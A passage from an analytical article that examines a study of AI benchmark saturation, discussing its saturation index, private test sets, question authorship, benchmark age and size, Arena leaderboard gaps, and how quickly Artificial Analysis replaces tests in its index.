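| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | Under 0.001 (very low) |
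| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | Under 0.001 (very low) |

All five change category, but their order stays the same. Across all 60 benchmarks, the two versions of the index had a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore much better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated. If all items counted, a benchmark now rated "high" could keep that rating only if it had 11 items or fewer, so the number of saturated benchmarks would almost certainly fall from 29 to 14 or below.

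Akhtar and colleagues say that most of the changes were between neighbouring categories. That may be true of the full set, but MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each fall by three categories.

Neither setting is clearly right. The default treats Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, as if it had 50. An 11.4-point gap is then only 1.2 standard errors, below the study's threshold of 1.96 for treating two models as different. With all 2,500 questions, the gap is 8.7 standard errors, far above that threshold.

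Counting every item causes a different problem. If five models are equally good and their errors are independent, chance alone typically puts the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth. The index would then be about 0.07, and a test that couldn't separate the models at all would get the label "low saturation". The categories make sense only with the default setting, so anyone who changes it would have to redraw them.

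### Hidden items

Surprisingly, the study found that hiding test items made no significant difference to saturation. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides for the same conference, also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, list private test sets under "myth busting" as a safeguard that does not prevent saturation.

The evidence for this is thin because only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half the benchmarks in each group were saturated, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 37 percentage points. Private tests could be far more or far less durable than public ones, and a study of this size would probably not detect the difference, so its failure to find a benefit doesn't show that there is none.

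The finding also doesn't bear on the main reason for hiding test items, which is to prevent contamination. Hiding them can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a benchmark last longer. If every model scores 98% on a test, the test is saturated whether or not its answers have leaked, but the scores are better evidence of ability if they haven't.

### Who wrote the questions

According to the paper's abstract, expert-written benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, but the body of the paper qualifies this claim. The 18 crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average than the 24 expert-written ones, and older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Expert-written benchmarks did look less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but with so few benchmarks of each age, it is hard to separate the effect of authorship from the effect of age.

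The paper cites ARC-AGI as an expert-designed test that had stayed unsaturated despite years of use, but the test's organisers have replaced it twice since 2019.

"Crowdsourced" here means that members of the public, often paid by the task, wrote the questions. A computer may mark the answers against a fixed key. Because the finding doesn't compare public voting with expert grading, it gives no reason to expect a leaderboard judged by experts to outlast one judged by visitors. ArenaHard, the benchmark in the sample most like Arena, uses a model to judge answers.

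### Age and size

A benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed all the properties together. Age had only a weak effect by itself. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend could be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test. That is plausible, but models also became more capable over the same years, which would raise scores on old tests without any tuning. The researchers also looked at each benchmark only once. Measuring how long benchmarks last would require following them from release and recording when the leading models' scores became too close to tell apart.

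The effect of size is partly built into the index. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so if the scores of 94% and 91% came from 10,000 items instead of 198, the default index would be 0.52 instead of 0.91. Some link between size and saturation would therefore appear even if large and small tests had identical scores.

The advice to use more items is still sound. By the ordinary formula, a test needs about 590 items for a gap between 94% and 91% to exceed the margin of error, and about 4,700 for a gap between 94% and 93%. But writing thousands of good questions is expensive, and expert-graded tests are often small, such as FrontierCode 2.0 with its 132 tasks.

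Several other features made no clear difference:

- Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as those with open answers.
- Tests in several languages looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average.
- Heavily cited benchmarks looked more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age.
- Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked items, were more saturated, but they were also nearly two years older. People have had longer to find the faults in an old test.

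The combined analysis explained 88% of the variation in the index, but one version of it estimated 20 effects from only 60 benchmarks. A model that estimates so many effects from so little data can fit existing benchmarks closely and still be unable to predict how long the next one will last.

### A leaderboard without a maximum score

A voting leaderboard such as Arena can't saturate in quite the same way, because visitors keep bringing new questions and a better model can always pull ahead. Even so, the scores at the top can bunch together. These are from the first week of September 2026, as IT之家 reported them:

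| Ranking | First | Fifth | Tenth | First against fifth, expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1507 ± 5 | 1499 ± 10 | 1492 ± 5 | 51% |
| Coding questions | 1552 ± 6 | 1546 ± 5 | 1533 ± 20 | 51% |
| Web development | 1797 ± 24 | 1674 ± 11 | 1625 ± 11 | 67% |

Arena's confidence intervals give the standard error needed for the saturation index. On the text ranking, the 8-point gap between first and fifth has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so R is 1.4 and S is 0.14. This counts as low saturation under the study's labels, even though the gap is within the margin of error. The labels don't apply to Arena because its intervals are based on every vote, while the study's default calculation doesn't use every item.

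The 15-point gap between first and tenth place better shows what happens when a crowd keeps voting. It is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but the first-place model would still beat the tenth only 52% of the time. A test with a fixed set of questions eventually loses the ability to detect differences between models, but a voting leaderboard like Arena can collect enough votes to detect differences that hardly any visitor would notice.

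Voting itself doesn't seem to cause the bunching of text scores, since the same platform separated models widely on web development. Claude Fable 5.1 led Claude Fable 5 by 133 points on the web-development board, enough to win 68% of the time, but trailed it by 3 points on the text board. Visitors comparing web pages can see whether a page works. Those comparing text may be asking questions that both models answer well, or missing the differences between the answers. The September scores don't show which, but missed differences would fit the much wider gaps that Surge AI's specialists found among nine of the same models.

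New models can also widen the gaps at the top of the ranking again. LMArena lists 13 additions to the text ranking in September. By 22 November, Arena (2026) had counted 9.2 million votes on 427 models, and three new Google models had taken the top three places. The gap between first and fifth had grown from 8 points to 20. A 20-point lead still gives the first-place model only a 53% win rate against the fifth, but a fixed test on which the leader already scored 99% couldn't have shown the new models' advantage.

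A change in which votes LMArena counts may have contributed. In May, it began counting battles that it inserts into 10% of ordinary one-model chats. The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals, and the prompts tend to be longer and harder. LMArena ignores these battles if the visitor skips the vote, so every one it counts has a winner. Adding votes without ties should push scores apart slightly even if no model changes, whereas scores move closer together when voters become harder to please.

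### How fast testers replace their tests

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes a dated history of changes to the index, which we can use to calculate how long each benchmark lasted. The table covers the benchmarks for which the history gives both the date they were added and the date they were removed.

| Test | Joined the index | Left | Months |
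|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | August 2025 | June 2026 | 10 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | August 2025 | October 2026 | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (computer tasks) | September 2025 | June 2026 | 9 |
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | September 2025 | June 2026 | 9 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | January 2026 | October 2026 | 9 |
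| CritPt (research physics) | January 2026 | October 2026 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |
| 𝜏³-Banking (customer support) | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 |

The median is nine months. None of the nine tests in October's version of the index was there in the same form in August. The index has also dropped older tests, including MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench in January, GPQA Diamond in September and, in October, Humanity's Last Exam, which was the study's example of a benchmark that still separated models well.

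These dates show how long one company considered a test worth including, not how long the test took to saturate. The history rarely includes a reason for a removal, and four of the nine tests in the table were replaced by newer versions, which may also have fixed errors. Artificial Analysis still runs some of the tests it removed, such as GPQA Diamond. But the fast turnover is a problem for anyone who needs a stable measure. Akhtar and Reuel warn that governments that write fixed lists of benchmarks into their rules often can't update the lists as fast as the benchmarks stop being useful.

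Dropping easy questions can prolong a test's life. CritPt's second version has 70 physics problems, but Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of them in its index. It left out the 30 that each of seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose two models both solve those 30, but the first solves 28 of the remaining 40 and the second solves 20. They score 83% and 71% on the full set, and 70% and 50% on the hard set. The gap is wider on the hard set, but it is still a difference of eight problems, so the shorter test provides no new evidence about which model is better.

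Choosing questions because models fail them can also make comparisons unfair. Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions by testing them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models of the time. Artificial Analysis therefore advises against using the test to compare those models with later ones, since it may be biased against the models used to select its questions.

### When saturation is good news

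Saturation can mean that models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues say this is a fair conclusion if the benchmark is well designed and measures a clearly defined ability. That conclusion is nearly justified for the best models on GSM8K, since they did about as well on a newly written set of similar problems. It isn't justified for SWE-bench Verified, because models probably passed some of the tasks by reproducing fixes they had memorised.

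A high average can also hide a weakness. A model might score 99% on a medical test and still get most of the questions about children's doses wrong, if there are only a few of them. Reporting results by topic would reveal this, although each topic's score would have a wider margin of error because it would be based on fewer questions.

For some uses, even a perfect score leaves too much doubt. A model that answers all 198 questions on a test correctly could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be good enough for school arithmetic, but if a million people ask which drugs are safe to take together, it could mean 15,000 wrong answers. A rival model with a tenth of that error rate would probably get the same perfect score.
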